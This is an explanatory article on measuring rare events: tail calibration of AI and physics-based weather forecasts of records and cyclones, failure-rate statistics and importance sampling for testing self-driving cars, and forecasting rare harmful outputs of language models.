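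*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) shows that using several scoring rules together doesn't solve the problem, and that weighted scores have it too. The result concerns behaviour further and further into the tail, so researchers can still compare forecasts at a fixed threshold, such as the current heat record.

As a further check, Allen and colleagues propose testing whether a forecast's probabilities for extremes are reliable. A forecast is calibrated if, for example, events with a forecast of 30 percent happen about 30 percent of the time. Tail calibration applies this idea to values above a high threshold *t* and has two parts. The first is whether such values occur as often as forecast:

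occurrence ratio = number of outcomes above t ÷ sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t

The ratio of observed events to the number the forecasts imply should approach 1 as the threshold rises. If the forecasts imply 100 heat records and 150 occur, the ratio is 1.5, and the forecasts understated the risk.

The second part is severity. For each outcome *y* above the threshold, researchers calculate:

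v = [F(y) − F(t)] ÷ [1 − F(t)]

Suppose a forecast gives a 10 percent chance of more than 40 °C and a 4 percent chance of more than 42 °C, and the temperature reaches 42 °C. Then *v* is (0.96 − 0.90) ÷ 0.10, or 0.6, meaning that 60 percent of the probability above 40 °C was for temperatures up to 42 °C. Over many extreme days, the values of *v* should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If most are close to 1, the extremes were more severe than forecast.

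The formal definition combines both parts. For every *u* between 0 and 1, the following should hold more and more closely as *t* rises:

number of outcomes above t with v ≤ u ÷ sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t ≈ u

A forecast can pass the usual calibration checks but fail a check of tail calibration, because errors in different directions can cancel out over the whole range but not in the tail. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) describes how to address this by adding a penalty for poor tail calibration to the training loss.

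A forecast can be calibrated without being useful. If an event happens on 10 percent of days, a forecaster who says "10 percent" every day is perfectly calibrated but can't tell anyone which days are dangerous. Testers therefore also need a proper score.

### Record weather in 2020

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, *Science Advances*, April 2026) presents the best-known evidence against the AI models. It compares GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the European weather centre's high-resolution physics-based model. All four models are deterministic, so their forecasts don't include probabilities.

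The researchers found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest winds in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each calendar month at every land point outside Antarctica. Any value in 2020 beyond these limits counted as a record, and most of the records were for heat.

Over all days in 2020, the AI models generally had smaller errors than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. HRES did better on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead and shrank after about five days. Results for 2018 were similar. The AI models also predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data.

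The researchers recognise that selecting cases by outcome exposes this comparison to the forecaster's dilemma, so they repeated it on cases where both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still had smaller errors. This method avoids the bias but leaves far fewer cases. It also excludes any record that only one model forecast, so it does not penalise GraphCast for records it missed or HRES for false alarms that it alone raised.

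The team also counted both false alarms and missed records while shifting all of a model's forecasts up or down, which gives a model with muted forecasts a fair chance to reach the record. HRES still found more records for a given rate of false alarms, a result that is harder to attribute to the dilemma. In the main version of this analysis, however, the researchers checked HRES against its own estimates of the weather and the AI models against ERA5, so the models were scored on different sets of records. The researchers also compared errors on a common set of records from HRES's estimates, and HRES had smaller errors than versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather designed for operational forecasting.

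### Why squared error mutes extremes

Developers train many single-forecast AI models to minimise squared error. Suppose the current weather gives a 90 percent chance of 35 °C in five days and a 10 percent chance of 43 °C. The expected squared error of a forecast *x* is:

0.9 × (35 − x)² + 0.1 × (43 − x)²

This is smallest at the average, 35.8 °C. If the record is 40 °C, the forecast that scores best on this measure will be below the record, even if the model has correctly learned that there is a 10 percent chance of breaking it. The forecast leaves out that chance, which someone preparing for a heatwave needs to know.

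Averaging also makes errors grow with the size of the extreme. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, the perfect forecast is on average one third of the outcome. It falls short by about 1.3 when the outcome is 2 and by 2 when the outcome is 3, although no forecaster with the same information could do better overall. *Beyond the record* uses this point to argue against the soft-cap interpretation, since errors would grow steadily even if a model could extrapolate beyond its training data without difficulty.

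Averaging alone does not explain why HRES has smaller errors on records, though. HRES produces one physically consistent forecast instead of an average. In the temperature example, a single run that reflected the true odds would show 43 °C one time in ten, so it would forecast records at the right rate. But on days that reach 43 °C, its average squared error would be 57.6, compared with 51.8 for the constant forecast of 35.8 °C. Such a run should therefore do slightly worse than the average, even on record days. The smaller errors of HRES must have another cause, such as better information about the coming days, a tendency towards stronger extremes, or the choice of reference data.

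Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, measured how much information the forecasts contain. For each place and lead time, they turned each single-value forecast into a set of probabilities based on what had happened after similar forecasts. The method assumes only that a higher forecast means a higher chance of high values. For example, if forecasts of 35.8 °C had often preceded a heatwave, the converted forecast would show that risk.

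After this conversion, GraphCast had better threshold-weighted scores than HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time in 2020. FuXi also did well. The researchers fitted the conversion to the same forecasts they scored, so the results show a model's potential rather than what a forecaster could have achieved at the time. In a separate check on Pangu-Weather and HRES, they fitted the conversion to data from 2018–2019 and applied it to 2020. The ranking mostly held for the highest and lowest 1 percent of values, but the scores generally fell further short of their potential as the thresholds became more extreme.

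Biegert and colleagues also report a parallel study of records in 2022, in which HRES and three AI models shared starting data and a reference. HRES contained the most information at short lead times but had no consistent advantage at longer ones. The AI models mostly missed records, while HRES mostly raised false alarms. The result at short lead times suggests that the short-range advantage Zhang and colleagues found for HRES may be partly real, even if scoring only the records made HRES look better than it was.

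### Probabilistic forecasts of the 2022 records

Newer AI systems produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible weather. This lets researchers score probabilities directly instead of reconstructing them from single forecasts. In June 2026, Dumé reported in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* that Zhang and Engelke's team was testing such systems and suspected the systems would have similar trouble with unprecedented weather.

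In October, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. They compared Google's WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (an operational version of GenCast) with the European centre's physics-based ensemble, the IFS, both with and without a standard statistical correction for its usual errors. They tested forecasts of temperatures over land in 2022 and defined a heat record as any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour.

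| Ensemble | Records above every member | Records observed ÷ expected | Improvement in Brier score over IFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS | 39–45% | 1.48 | – |
| Corrected IFS | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 0.94–0.96 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | about 0.97 | 24% |

The first column covers forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead, and the other two cover forecasts three days ahead. When a record exceeds every member of an ensemble, nobody could have foreseen it from that ensemble. This was the case for about 40 percent of records with the IFS, but at most 17 percent with WeatherNext 2.

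That contrast comes only from days when a record was broken, so it is also open to the forecaster's dilemma. The corrected IFS missed as few records as WeatherNext 2, but partly because it forecast too many. Only 72 records occurred for every 100 its forecasts implied. The Brier score penalizes those false alarms, and on that measure the corrected IFS was well behind both AI systems. The AI systems' good Brier scores, combined with occurrence ratios close to 1, are therefore better evidence for them. Their forecasts of how far temperatures would exceed the record were also well calibrated.

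Wessel and colleagues also compared HRES, a single run, with the average of the IFS ensemble. On record days, HRES forecast higher temperatures than the average more than 80 percent of the time, and its errors were much smaller. Both forecasts are physics-based, so a large difference in errors on records need not reflect a difference between physics and AI. The researchers attribute the gap to averaging. But a single run should be above the average of a well-calibrated ensemble only about half the time, so the ensemble also seems to have been too cool. Actual temperatures were above the whole IFS ensemble far more often than below it, which supports this explanation.

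### How the reference data change the ranking

To score a forecast, researchers need to know what the weather was, but their sources differ on extremes. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the estimates that HRES forecasts start from. These contain 795,818 heat records for 2022, compared with 622,799 in ERA5, and only 317,268 appear in both. Many of the records that don't match are close to each other in time and place.

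When the researchers used ERA5 instead, the IFS had a better Brier score than the two AI systems for heat records three days ahead, when it is night over most land areas. Twelve hours later, in the daytime, the AI systems scored better. Google had adjusted both systems to the HRES estimates, which show more detail in mountains than ERA5, and much of that detail counts as an error if ERA5 is the reference. An older version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 showed the opposite pattern in 2020. It clearly beat the IFS on ERA5 but did worst of all the models on the HRES estimates.

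Weather station measurements can be used to settle the question, although they are not fully independent because both sets of estimates use them. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier scores for records were 10 percent better than those of the IFS three days ahead and 19 percent better three and a half days ahead. But records remained hard to forecast. Between 50 and 52 percent were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 percent for the IFS.

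*Beyond the record*, also from October, reports broadly similar results for heat. The study used a coarser grid and took ERA5 as the main reference. It measured the margin by which each event exceeded the old record, relative to the usual year-to-year variation in monthly extremes at that place. The four AI ensembles did better than the IFS on heat and cold at almost every lead time and margin. For heat, their advantage grew with the margin, partly because the IFS forecast far too many large records. Wessel and colleagues found the opposite error in the IFS, so the direction of a model's bias can depend on the test. For wind, the AI systems' advantage shrank at larger margins and longer lead times.

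These results weaken the claim that AI weather models in general do worse on records, but they don't show that the models can predict weather far beyond their training data. As with the Dubai rain, a local record may resemble weather from elsewhere in the training data. Wessel and colleagues also defined records using data only up to 2017, so WeatherNext 2's later training data may include hotter weather at some of the same places. The FourCastNet experiment, which removed strong storms from the training data, gives more direct evidence of whether a model can go beyond its training data, though for an older model.

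The studies also address different practical questions. Zhang and colleagues' results are a good reason not to treat a single AI forecast of 35.8 °C as assurance that no record will be broken. The October results suggest that a weather service choosing an ensemble for heat warnings should seriously consider an AI one. Neither result is much evidence about rainfall, which none of these tests of probabilistic systems covered.

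### Cyclones: better tracks, weak winds

For cyclones, the result depends on whether models are scored on where a storm will go or how strong it will be. Chalumeau and colleagues compared the IFS with operational GenCast and FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on storms from 2025. They used the positions in each ensemble to map where the storm was likely to be, then scored the probability density at its actual location. This is more informative than measuring the distance to the ensemble's average position. If half the forecasts take a storm north of an island and half take it south, the average track may cross the island even though no forecast put the storm there.

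FGN had a better track score than the IFS for about 90 percent of the 41 storms, and GenCast did for 78 percent. FGN was also the best at placing the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure. To test placement separately from strength, the researchers compared where the top tenth of wind speeds occurred in each forecast and in the reference data. A model whose winds were all 20 percent too weak could still get a perfect result on this test.

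The two AI models, FGN and GenCast, underestimated peak winds at short and medium lead times, while the IFS stayed within 10 percent of the reference on average. The AI ensembles were also too narrow, so the actual winds fell outside their range too often. Squared-error training can't explain the weak winds, because both models were trained to produce a range of outcomes and the researchers took each member's peak wind before averaging. Both models produced storms with strengths closer to those in ERA5, which underestimates cyclone winds and supplied most of their training data. Training on ERA5 is therefore a plausible cause, but the study did not test it by retraining the models.

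Lower pressure came with stronger wind almost as consistently in the models' forecasts as in the reference data. The rank correlation between pressure and wind was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the reference data. (A correlation of −1 would mean that ranking the storms from lowest to highest pressure gave the same order as ranking them from strongest to weakest wind.) A forecaster might therefore be able to correct the winds for a known bias without losing the better track, although the correction would need to be tested on new storms.

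The 90 percent figure also depends on which storms the researchers kept. Of 53 storms that reached hurricane strength, they scored the tracks of only the 41 that appeared in at least ten members of every ensemble at five or more of the same lead times. The 12 they left out may include some of the hardest to forecast. On average over all 53, the storm appeared in 79 percent of FGN's members and 66 percent of the IFS's, so leaving out the 12 probably didn't conceal a general advantage for the physics-based model. But because the study started from storms that really formed, it can't show how often each model predicts a hurricane that never appears. A model that produced too many storms could benefit from the lack of a penalty for false alarms.

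Chalumeau and colleagues note that an American physics-based ensemble had better track scores than the AI ensembles in TCBench, another cyclone benchmark from 2026. The two benchmarks used different models, seasons and scores, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

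## Estimating how often a rare failure occurs

A good score on rare events shows that a model usually copes when such an event happens. People deciding whether to use the model also need to know how often the event and a failure will occur together. For a single kind of event, the calculation is:

rate of failure = probability of the event × probability of failure when it happens

If storms affect 0.1 percent of a car's trips and the car fails on 10 percent of stormy trips, storms cause a failure on one trip in 10,000. If the car also ignores every officer on horseback, but meets one on only one trip in ten million, it fails for that reason 1,000 times less often. Testers can stage or simulate storms to measure how often the car fails in them, but they need real-world data to learn how often storms occur.

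### The rule of three

A car that obeys all 300 traffic officers it meets in a test may still have a fault. A car that fails once in 1,000 encounters would pass this test 74 percent of the time.

If the car fails with probability *p* and the encounters are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* encounters is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that fits reasonably well with a clean record, testers set this chance to 5 percent:

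(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. After 300 successes with no failures, testers can state with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent, because a car with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing all 300 trials. The probability that the rate is below 1 percent also depends on what was known about the car before the test, so it need not be 95 percent.

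If the car fails once, the limit rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, and if it fails twice, to 6.3 ÷ n. If engineers fix the software after a failure, they have to start counting again, because the earlier encounters tested a different version. The encounters must also differ enough to count as independent. Testers learn little about how the car responds to other officers from 300 encounters with the same officer at the same junction.

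*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites safety targets of one failure per 10,000 items for robots that handle objects and one per billion flight hours for aircraft. Under the rule, a robot could show that it meets its target by handling 30,000 items without a failure, but an aircraft would need three billion failure-free flight hours.

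### The cost of plain sampling

An upper limit may be enough to approve a system, but comparing two systems requires an actual estimate of the failure rate. The simplest method is plain sampling, in which testers draw cases in the proportions that occur in use and count the failures. In *n* cases they expect np failures, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). Dividing the second by the first gives the relative error:

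relative error = √((1 − p) ÷ (np)) ≈ 1 ÷ √(np)

The precision of the estimated failure rate depends almost entirely on the number of failures. A test with 25 failures has a relative error of about 20 percent, and one with 100 failures has an error of about 10 percent. To expect 100 failures, testers need 100 ÷ p trials, where p is the probability of failure on each trial. If a self-driving car fails on one trip in 10,000, that is a million trips. A failure ten times rarer requires ten times as many trips, and halving the error requires four times as many.

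### RAND's estimate for self-driving cars

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, applied this arithmetic to road tests. They used the US rates for human drivers in 2013, which were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. For each rate, they calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show the following with 95 percent confidence:

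| What the test must show | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if the cars have no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than for human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 275 million miles come from the rule of three, which here means dividing 3 by 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Driving 11 billion miles would give the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement, compared with 50 percent for 5 billion miles.

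Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not prove the cars safe before developers sold them. They also considered their figures optimistic, because they had treated the death rate for human drivers as known and fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and two estimates from the carmaking industry for using the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This hardly affects the estimate of 11 billion miles, because the fleet would have about 99 deaths over that distance, but it matters much more for very safe cars. For a fleet with a death rate 90 percent below the human one, RAND's formula gives about 70 million miles, which is too few because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. A fleet with that 90 percent lower rate would have a 74 percent chance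 of completing the 275 million miles without a death.

Waymo has since reported more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, close to RAND's lowest mileage requirement for deaths. That distance would nearly be enough if no crash had been fatal, but a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The company had covered just over 220 million miles by the end of March, according to Quartz (2026), so it added about 50 million in the following quarter. At that pace, 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years.

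Common crashes are much easier to measure. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 4.06 for human drivers. Over the study's roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's rate corresponds to about 64 crashes and a relative error of 12 or 13 percent, far too small to explain the gap. But such figures apply only to similar driving. Analysts cited by Quartz note that Waymo's cars stay on urban roads the company has already mapped, whereas RAND's death rate covers all US roads.

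### Importance sampling

Testers can reduce the number of trials by making the rare event common in the test and correcting for this afterwards. The method is called importance sampling. Let P(x) be the probability of case *x* in real use, and let f(x) be 1 if the system fails on that case and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is the sum of P(x) × f(x) over all cases. If the test instead draws case *x* with probability Q(x), multiplying and dividing by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

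p = Σ P(x) × f(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x) ÷ Q(x)] × f(x)

Testers can therefore sample from *Q*, give each failure the weight P(x) ÷ Q(x), and divide the total weight by the number of samples.

In the storm example, suppose the car fails only in storms and the testers make half of their simulated trips stormy:

| | Share of real trips | Share of test trips | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 |
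| No storm | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 |

In 1,000 simulated trips, about 500 are stormy and about 50 of those end in failure. The estimate is 50 × 0.002 ÷ 1,000, or one in 10,000, which matches the true rate. Each simulated trip has a 5 percent chance of failure, so the relative error is √(0.95 ÷ 50), or about 14 percent. Plain sampling would need about 526,000 trips for the same precision.

If every test trip were stormy, the relative error would fall to 9.5 percent, but the testers would never discover a failure in good weather. In theory, the best choice of *Q* would include only failures, in proportion to how often they occur in reality. Every sample would then have the weight *p*, so one sample would be enough to determine *p*. But testers would already need to know *p* to construct this distribution, so they have to approximate it.

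### How importance sampling can miss a cause

The method works badly if *Q* rarely includes an important cause of failure. Suppose the car also fails when low sun hides a traffic officer. This glare affects 0.05 percent of real trips and causes a failure on 40 percent of those, which adds two failures per 10,000 trips. Together with the storms, the true failure rate is three in 10,000. The testers are concentrating on storms, so they use a distribution in which only one trip in 100,000 has glare.

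A test of 1,000 trips then has a 99 percent chance of including no glare. The testers will usually report about one failure in 10,000, with an error of about 14 percent, even though the true rate is three times as high. They calculate the error from the failures they have seen, so it can't account for a cause that is missing from the sample.

Occasionally, a test includes a trip with glare, which has a weight of 0.0005 ÷ 0.00001, or 50. If the car fails on that trip, the estimate jumps to about 5 percent, more than 160 times the true rate. The estimate is "unbiased", meaning that its average over a huge number of repeated tests is right, but the result of a single test can be far off. If *Q* leaves out glare, even the average is too low.

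One safeguard is to draw some of the trips in their real proportions. If a tenth are drawn this way, no weight can exceed 10. This prevents the wild overestimates, but the testers would still need about 50,000 trips to expect one failure from glare.

### A highway test in 2018

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) published an early large-scale application to driving, *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. They simulated a two-kilometre stretch of highway in Emeryville, California, with a self-driving car and five other vehicles. They trained models on videos of real traffic to imitate human drivers. They counted a drive as dangerous if the time to a collision fell below a threshold.

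To find a useful *Q*, they used the cross-entropy method:

1. Simulate a batch of drives.
2. Select the most dangerous ones, such as the worst 1 percent.
3. Shift the starting positions, speeds and driving styles towards those in the selected drives, taking the weights into account.
4. Repeat with the new distribution.

The procedure learned to box in the self-driving car and make the vehicles behind it about 20 percent faster. The altered traffic produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary simulated traffic. For a car that relied mainly on lidar, the estimates at the strictest threshold were:

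| Method | Drives | Dangerous events per million drives | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1,300,000 | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Plain sampling | 100,000 | 20.0 | 14.1 |
| Importance sampling | 100,000 | 19.8 | 8.9 |

Importance sampling was more precise for the same number of drives, but the table doesn't count the 500,000 drives used to find the altered distribution. Plain sampling with all 600,000 drives would have had a relative error of about 37 percent, compared with 45 percent for importance sampling. The search is easier to justify if testers can reuse its result.

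The estimates may also have been too low. Importance sampling gave a lower figure than plain sampling in seven of the eight comparisons that O'Kelly and colleagues published. In one test of a camera-based car, it gave 19 dangerous events per 100,000 drives, compared with 43 for plain sampling. This pattern would appear if importance sampling had missed a cause of danger. But the thresholds overlap, so the comparisons aren't independent, and some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

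### The curse of rarity

*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) named the difficulty behind both testing and training on rare events. Because most data contain almost no information about a rare event, the amount of data needed grows rapidly as the event becomes rarer.

The better-known "curse of dimensionality" is a different problem, which arises because the number of possible cases grows exponentially with the number of variables. If each variable has ten possible values, three variables give 1,000 combinations and ten give 10 billion. A long drive among many other vehicles involves far more than ten variables.

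Rarity also makes training harder. A training method uses a batch of examples to estimate how to adjust a model. If only one example in a million is informative, the others contribute mostly noise. Under a simplifying assumption, Liu and Feng prove that the variance of this estimate is then at least a million times higher than if the method ignored the uninformative examples. A driving model must learn from crashes and also from near misses in which the car did the right thing.

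The curses of dimensionality and rarity each make the usual remedy for the other less effective. Deep learning works well with many variables but needs many informative examples, which are scarce when failures are rare. Importance sampling handles rare events but can fail when there are many variables, because the weight of a drive is the product of the weights for all its altered parts. If changing one independent variable increases the average squared weight by 10 percent, changing 100 such variables multiplies it by 1.1^100, or nearly 14,000, so a few samples with enormous weights can dominate the estimate.

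### Changing only the critical moments

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) reduced this problem by leaving most of each drive unchanged. The surrounding vehicles behave like ordinary traffic until a dangerous moment, when a neural network may make one of them cut in or brake, for example. Only the altered manoeuvres change the weight of the drive. They also trained the network only on critical moments, which in a related experiment meant discarding 99.3 percent of the time steps.

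Feng and colleagues' basic test used 400-metre drives on a simulated two-lane highway. In ordinary traffic, the car crashed about 1.6 times per 10 million drives. In the altered traffic, it crashed about once every 310 drives, roughly 20,000 times as often. After weighting, the crash rate from the altered traffic agreed with the rate they had measured directly in 234 million simulated drives in ordinary traffic.

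To estimate the crash rate to within 30 percent at 90 percent confidence, the researchers needed 190 million drives in ordinary traffic but only about 91,000 in altered traffic, a reduction by a factor of about 2,100. In ordinary traffic, about 30 crashes are enough for this precision because every crash has the same weight. The test in altered traffic needed nearly 300 because the crashes had different weights. The same altered traffic gave a similar reduction for a second simulated car, so testers may not have to train a new version of the traffic for every car.

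The researchers then drove a real car on two test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic around it. They reached the same precision after 156 drives on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. They calculated that ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million drives on each.

A high crash count does not guarantee an accurate estimate of the crash rate. In one unsuccessful version, Feng and colleagues let the network collect its training data from the traffic it was currently generating. The number of crashes rose during training, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. They could detect the error only because they had results from ordinary traffic for comparison. Testers would not have this check for a failure too rare to measure directly.

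The tests also covered only part of what can go wrong on a road. The researchers varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles but not, for example, the weather, so their crash rates don't account for storms.

### Extreme heatwaves from 400 simulations

Weather researchers can use a related method called splitting. They run many simulations at once and pause them at intervals. They copy the runs that seem to be heading for the extreme event, drop some of the others, and adjust the weights to compensate. If they split one run into two, each copy gets half the original weight.

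It can be hard to tell which runs are promising. The current temperature is a useful guide for a hot summer, but a week-long heatwave can develop from a weather pattern that isn't hot yet, so selecting the hottest runs may discard those that would produce one. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues used an AI weather model to choose the runs in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (2025).

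The researchers started 400 runs of PlaSim, a fairly simple physics-based climate model, each beginning on July 2. Every five days, the AI model made 100 forecasts for each run, predicting the temperature in the first week of August. In the later rounds, the runs with the hottest average forecasts were more likely to be copied. The researchers slightly disturbed the copies so that they would develop differently.

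PlaSim is cheap enough that they could check the results against 50,000 ordinary runs. For France and the US Midwest, their 400 runs gave accurate frequencies even for heatwaves expected only once in 50,000 years. The other methods did worse:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| 400 ordinary PlaSim runs | Accurate only up to about once in 50 years |
| 400 runs selected by current temperature | Falsely suggested an upper limit on heatwaves beyond about once in 100 years |
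| 50,000 runs of the AI model alone | Wrong even for events expected once in a decade |
| Extreme value theory, fitted to 400 ordinary runs | Consistent with the right answer, but with up to four times the uncertainty |

Researchers use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to extrapolate beyond their data. It doesn't produce simulated heatwaves whose causes they can study, as splitting does.

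The most useful result is that the AI model was poor at estimating how often heatwaves occur, but good enough at identifying the runs most likely to produce one. PlaSim still generated the weather, and the weights corrected for selecting those runs, so a moderately inaccurate AI model made the method less efficient but did not necessarily make its answer wrong.

For events expected once in 10,000 years, splitting produced examples more than 100 times as efficiently as ordinary runs. The saving was smaller for estimating probabilities precisely in France, where it peaked at a factor of 25 and fell to 10 for the rarest events. Lancelin and colleagues attribute this fall mainly to sampling error. They kept the climate constant and did not test whether PlaSim's heatwaves are as frequent as real ones.

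He and colleagues distinguish three reasons an estimate from simulation can differ from the real failure rate: there were too few samples, the simulated system behaves differently from the real one, or the simulated surroundings are unrealistic. Running more simulations reduces only the sampling error. Importance sampling can achieve the same reduction with fewer simulations, but it can't correct an inaccurate simulator.

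He and colleagues also suggest proving mathematically that a system is safe in some situations and sampling only from the rest. If engineers could prove safety in 99 percent of cases, failures would be 100 times as common among the remaining cases, and plain sampling would need about a hundredth as many trials. Such proofs are still impractical for most complex systems.

### Searching for failures and estimating their frequency

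Searching for failures serves a different purpose from estimating how often they occur. Engineers need only one clear example to repair a fault, however unlikely that example is, so they can use any method that finds examples quickly. For instance, CATS4ML's participants used misleading photographs, and Hakim and Agrawal turned Hurricane Fiona into a stronger storm.

The share of search attempts that find a failure is not the failure rate. Anyone who used the unweighted crash count from Feng and colleagues' altered traffic would overestimate the danger by a factor of about 20,000. A search without known sampling probabilities can't be corrected with weights, because the weights are calculated from those probabilities.

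A search that finds no failures is equally hard to convert into a failure rate. Suppose an engineer tests a car on 300 scenes chosen for their difficulty, and it handles them all. This may be better evidence than 300 ordinary scenes, but the rule of three doesn't give a limit on the failure rate in ordinary traffic. The engineer may also have missed the scenes where the car would fail.

Importance sampling can both find failures and estimate how often they occur, if testers keep the weights. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that it can rank dangerous scenes by how likely they are in normal traffic, which helps engineers decide what to repair first. If the traffic model is inaccurate, the estimated frequencies will be wrong, but the dangerous scenes may still reveal real faults. After repairing them, engineers need new samples to estimate the remaining failure rate. Researchers have also applied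 importance sampling to rare outputs of language models.

### When the event's own probability is uncertain

All these estimates depend on how often the event occurs in real use, which may be much less certain than how the system responds to it. If four storms occurred in 4,000 days of records, the best estimate is one storm per 1,000 days, but its relative error is about 50 percent. A 14 percent error from the simulations adds little to that, and running more simulations would make the final figure look more precise than it is.

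If the event has never occurred, the record gives only an upper limit on its probability. Forty years without a city-wide blackout are compatible with a yearly probability of up to about 7 percent. Physical models may narrow the range, but the result depends on the models' assumptions, as with Lin and Emanuel's estimate for the Tampa storm surge.

The probability can also change. A warming climate makes past heatwaves a poor guide to future ones. A company can change its own exposure. Waymo takes cars off the road before a storm, so the share of its trips taken in storms may be much lower than the share of days with storms. A robotaxi service that expands to a city with frequent floods increases its exposure.

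Testers can account for some of these changes without new simulations if they report the failure rate during the event separately from the event's probability. If storms become three times as common in the storm example, the weight of each stormy trip rises from 0.002 to 0.006, and the estimate from the same 50 failures rises to three in 10,000. This works only if the storms are otherwise unchanged. If they also become more severe, the car may fail on more than 10 percent of stormy trips, and the testers need enough severe storms in their sample to measure the new rate.

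## Forecasting rare outputs of language models

A company might test a language model on thousands of queries before release, and users might then send it billions. If one query in a million leads to a harmful answer, a test of 1,000 queries has a 99.9 percent chance of finding none, while a billion queries would produce about 1,000. A test can therefore miss a familiar kind of failure, such as giving instructions for making a poison, that is practically certain to occur in use.

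A failure can be rare because few queries provoke it, or because the model rarely gives the harmful answer even to a query that can provoke it. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same query may get 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), plain sampling is infeasible for outputs with probabilities between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

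### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test query by estimating its elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. A hundred queries that the model refused may still have very different elicitation probabilities, and the highest ones give an idea of how high the probabilities would go in a larger set of queries.

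The method has five steps:

1. Collect test queries from the same source as the queries expected in use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each query.
3. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier queries.
4. Take the ten highest scores, estimate the share *S* of all queries that would score higher than each, and fit a straight line to ln S.
5. Extend the line to the score that only one query in *n* would exceed, where *n* is the number of queries expected in use.

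The fitted line is ln S = aψ + b, where *a* is negative because higher scores are rarer. For the score *Q* that one query in *n* exceeds, *S* is 1/n, so:

−ln n = aQ + b

Q = −(ln n + b) ÷ a

The paper prints the last line with a minus sign in front of *b*, apparently by mistake, since that version doesn't follow from the line before it. Converting the score back into a probability gives:

−ln p = e^(−Q) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

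Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies −ln p by the same factor, which is less than 1. Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.000001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.0001. Between these two points, −ln p falls by a third, so the forecast multiplies it by two thirds at every further step:

| Number of queries | −ln p | Probability for the riskiest query |
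|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 0.017 |

The double logarithm keeps the forecast between 0 and 1. If the probability itself kept rising a hundredfold at each step, it would reach 1 at 100,000 queries and an impossible 100 at a million.

Extending the line magnifies small measurement errors. If the probability at 1,000 queries were 0.00005 instead of 0.0001, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 0.017 to 0.006. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this problem, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts remain sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test.

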